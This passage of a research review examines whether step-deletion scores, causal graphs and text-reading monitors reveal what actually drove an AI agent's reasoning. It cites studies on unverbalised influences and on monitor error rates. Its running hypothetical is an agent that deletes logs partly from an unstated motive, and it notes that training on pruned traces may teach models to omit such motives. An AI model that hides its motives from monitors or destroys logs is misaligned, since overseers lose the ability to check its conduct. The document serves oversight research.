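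The 61.9% figure is also less reliable than it looks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, agreement was about 90% for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 but 19% for the 14-billion version. A difference that large between models in one family probably comes from how the method detects answers. Agreement was lowest on a planning benchmark where writing a trace helped a great deal, yet a model that had settled on the right answer at the start shouldn't have needed the trace. The method counts an answer as stated once its text appears, so it may be counting candidate answers that the model mentions along the way.

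Three language models judged cases from the text alone, and in most of them they gave a different label from the internal method. Li, Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that judges who read only the text miss the problem. But in 82% of cases the judges chose "premature convergence", which also means the model settled early, so they may have missed less than the disagreement suggests.

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) test whether each step depends on the earlier steps that appear to support it. They have a strong language model draw a graph of which steps follow from which, then measure how much the original model's predictions for a step depend on the supports in that graph and how much on the rest of the earlier text. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the share of dependence on text outside those supports, averaged across a trace, was 18% on the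 easier of two sets of mathematics problems, 20% on the harder set, and 26% on questions that combine facts from several articles. For the final answer alone, the share was only 3% to 5%.

To test the measure, the researchers gave the model its own earlier answer, said that an expert had endorsed it, and told the model not to mention this. The share for the final answer rose on all three datasets, from 3.1% to 5.0%, from 2.9% to 6.2% and from 5.5% to 7.7%. The measure therefore responds to hidden help, but the changes are small. An overseer with a single trace and nothing to compare it with couldn't tell whether 5% was normal.

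Redundant reasons cause trouble here too. The graph gives each step only one minimal set of supports, so it can list either M or the pair A and P for the decision to delete the logs, but not both. If it lists A and P, any reliance on M counts as unfaithful, even though the agent stated M openly.

### Did the troubling sentence play no part?

A leave-one-out score of zero can't support this claim, because it shows only that the rest of the trace was enough without the sentence. Bürger and colleagues make the same point about facts in a prompt. Let p₁ be the rate at which a model gives an answer when a fact is present, and p₀ the rate when it is absent. The share of those answers that the fact influenced is at least

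(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

In their example, a model makes the right diagnosis every time it sees a certain laboratory value and half the time without it. The formula gives 1/2, but the model may have relied on the value every time it was present and used other evidence only when it was missing. In the logs case, the agent acts with or without M, so p₁ and p₀ are both 1 and the formula gives 0. The motive could still have influenced none of the deletions or all of them. Bürger and colleagues therefore say that their method never shows that a factor had no influence.

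A minimal sufficient set doesn't prove that M played no part either. The agent could have acted without M because {A, P} is sufficient, but {M} is also a minimal sufficient set, so the agent could have acted without the policy too. An overseer who took the first set as proof that M played no part would have to take the second as proof that the policy played none.

To support the claim by deleting steps, the overseer has to show that the sentence makes no difference whichever other steps are present. F passes this test, which takes eight comparisons in a trace of four steps. In a long trace, the overseer can check only some combinations and should say which, for example "removing this sentence together with any one other step never changed the action". A degree of responsibility of 0 supports the claim only if the search for it was complete.

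Even a complete search covers only the finished text. The agent may have looked up the log policy because it wanted an excuse to delete the logs. M would then have led to A and P, and deleting M afterwards would leave both in place. Resampling from the point before M could reveal this, unless the motive returns in different words or remains in the prompt, as it did in the blackmail case.

### Did the task require written reasoning?

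This claim is about the whole trace, so the relevant figure is v(∅), which measures how well the model does with no trace. Using it assumes that the model had a fair chance to answer directly. Bürger and colleagues count a trace as necessary if the model's probability of giving the answer without it is below 1%. Leave-one-out scores can badly mislead an overseer here. In the logs example, every step scores 0, yet the agent takes no action if we delete the whole trace.

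Corruption tests can mislead in the other direction, because a model that follows a planted error is using the text but might have answered correctly without any. Jia and Mu still provide useful evidence about when models use what they have written. Besides Gemma, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-7B. The table shows how often a planted error led to a wrong answer.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
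|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma, with higher rates and lower accuracy on every benchmark. R1-Distill resisted most errors, and its rate was lower on MMLU than on GSM8K even though GSM8K was harder for it. Difficulty therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for every kind of model. Within MMLU, where the question format stays the same, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts.

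Some of the rates for BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest benchmark, are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's results and found that 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases had followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to task difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. The type of error still mattered on multistep arithmetic, where altered numbers misled Gemma 64.5% of the time and misleading sentences only 18.6%.

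They argue that monitors face a structural problem, because on easy tasks the trace may have no bearing on the answer, and on hard tasks the model follows an error before a monitor can step in. The claim about hard tasks assumes the monitor must intervene while the model is still reasoning. A monitor could still prevent harm by reading the finished trace and blocking the action.

A more serious difficulty is that a model may need its trace for the task without needing to write down what a monitor is looking for. Bürger and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient, and removed one fact at a time. They looked at cases where the model almost never found the right diagnosis without reasoning and the fact had a measurable effect. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a recorded query about the drug thyroxine influenced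 at least 24%. The traces almost never used either fact as a reason.

Perhaps the model needed the trace for something else, such as interpreting laboratory values, and used the patient's sex only when it answered. To test this, the researchers took traces written without the fact and added the fact to the prompt at the point where the model had settled on an answer, keeping the reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the fact.

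### Can a reviewer do without the step?

Here the premise is that the reviewer reaches the same judgment from the shortened trace. The scores so far use the model's answer or action as v, but for this claim v should be the reviewer's verdict. If a reviewer flags the agent's trace whenever it contains M, M has a leave-one-out score of 1 and the other steps score 0. A score based on the agent's action would let us delete M first.

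Studies of pruning, like the one by Zhao and colleagues, usually check only whether the model stays accurate. Liu, Zhang and Lei removed every step that didn't lead to the answer in their graph, and accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. This result is useful for saving computing time, but the removed steps could include an idea the model considered and dropped, or a second reason for what it did, and a reviewer may need to see both.

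The risk is greater if developers train on the shortened traces, as Liu, Zhang and Lei do to make reasoning more efficient. If A and P had been the supports for deleting the logs in their graph, the training example would omit M, and the model might learn to leave such motives out. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests whether this happens in practice by changing a model's answer through an intervention and asking a monitor to detect the influence from the trace alone. As the title indicates, training for shorter reasoning doesn't always make the influence harder to detect.

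A researcher could test a particular cut by giving reviewers full and shortened versions of traces with known problems. The reviewers would have to be competent, since a poor reviewer may miss the problem in both versions and give the same verdict on each. Li, Ma and colleagues had three OpenAI models judge analyses of possible security flaws. The judges saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the judges chose the right label 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%. Across three models, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

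### Does a monitor need causal scores?

Some researchers think overseers should worry less about which steps caused an answer and more about whether the text reveals the behaviour. The evaluation organisation METR makes this case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. OpenAI's o3 then read the problem, the trace and the output, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had solved the problem honestly. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the model used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. It still caught about 99% when the clues were simple enough to use without reasoning about them, even though the traces often didn't mention such clues.

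*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate traces for legibility and coverage, but doesn't test whether any step affects the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can leave out a hint without being unfaithful.

This view is right about raising an alarm. A monitor should flag sentence M whatever its score, because it is evidence about the agent even if the policy would have led to the same deletion. A high causal score also doesn't help if the monitor can't recognise the problem, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also argues.

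METR's results may not carry over to subtler influences. Its models reached answers they couldn't derive, which left a visible gap in the reasoning, whereas a patient's sex, as one of 22 facts, leaves no such gap. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model has to reason at length about the behaviour, which would cover many elaborate plans but not a slight bias. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues.

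If 100 runs in 100,000 involved misconduct, a detector with METR's error rates would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 others. A reviewer would then have to work out which flagged runs were harmless. In the logs case, the reviewer would need the full trace and the results of the joint deletions, because the leave-one-out scores and one of the two greedy searches would make the agent look innocent.
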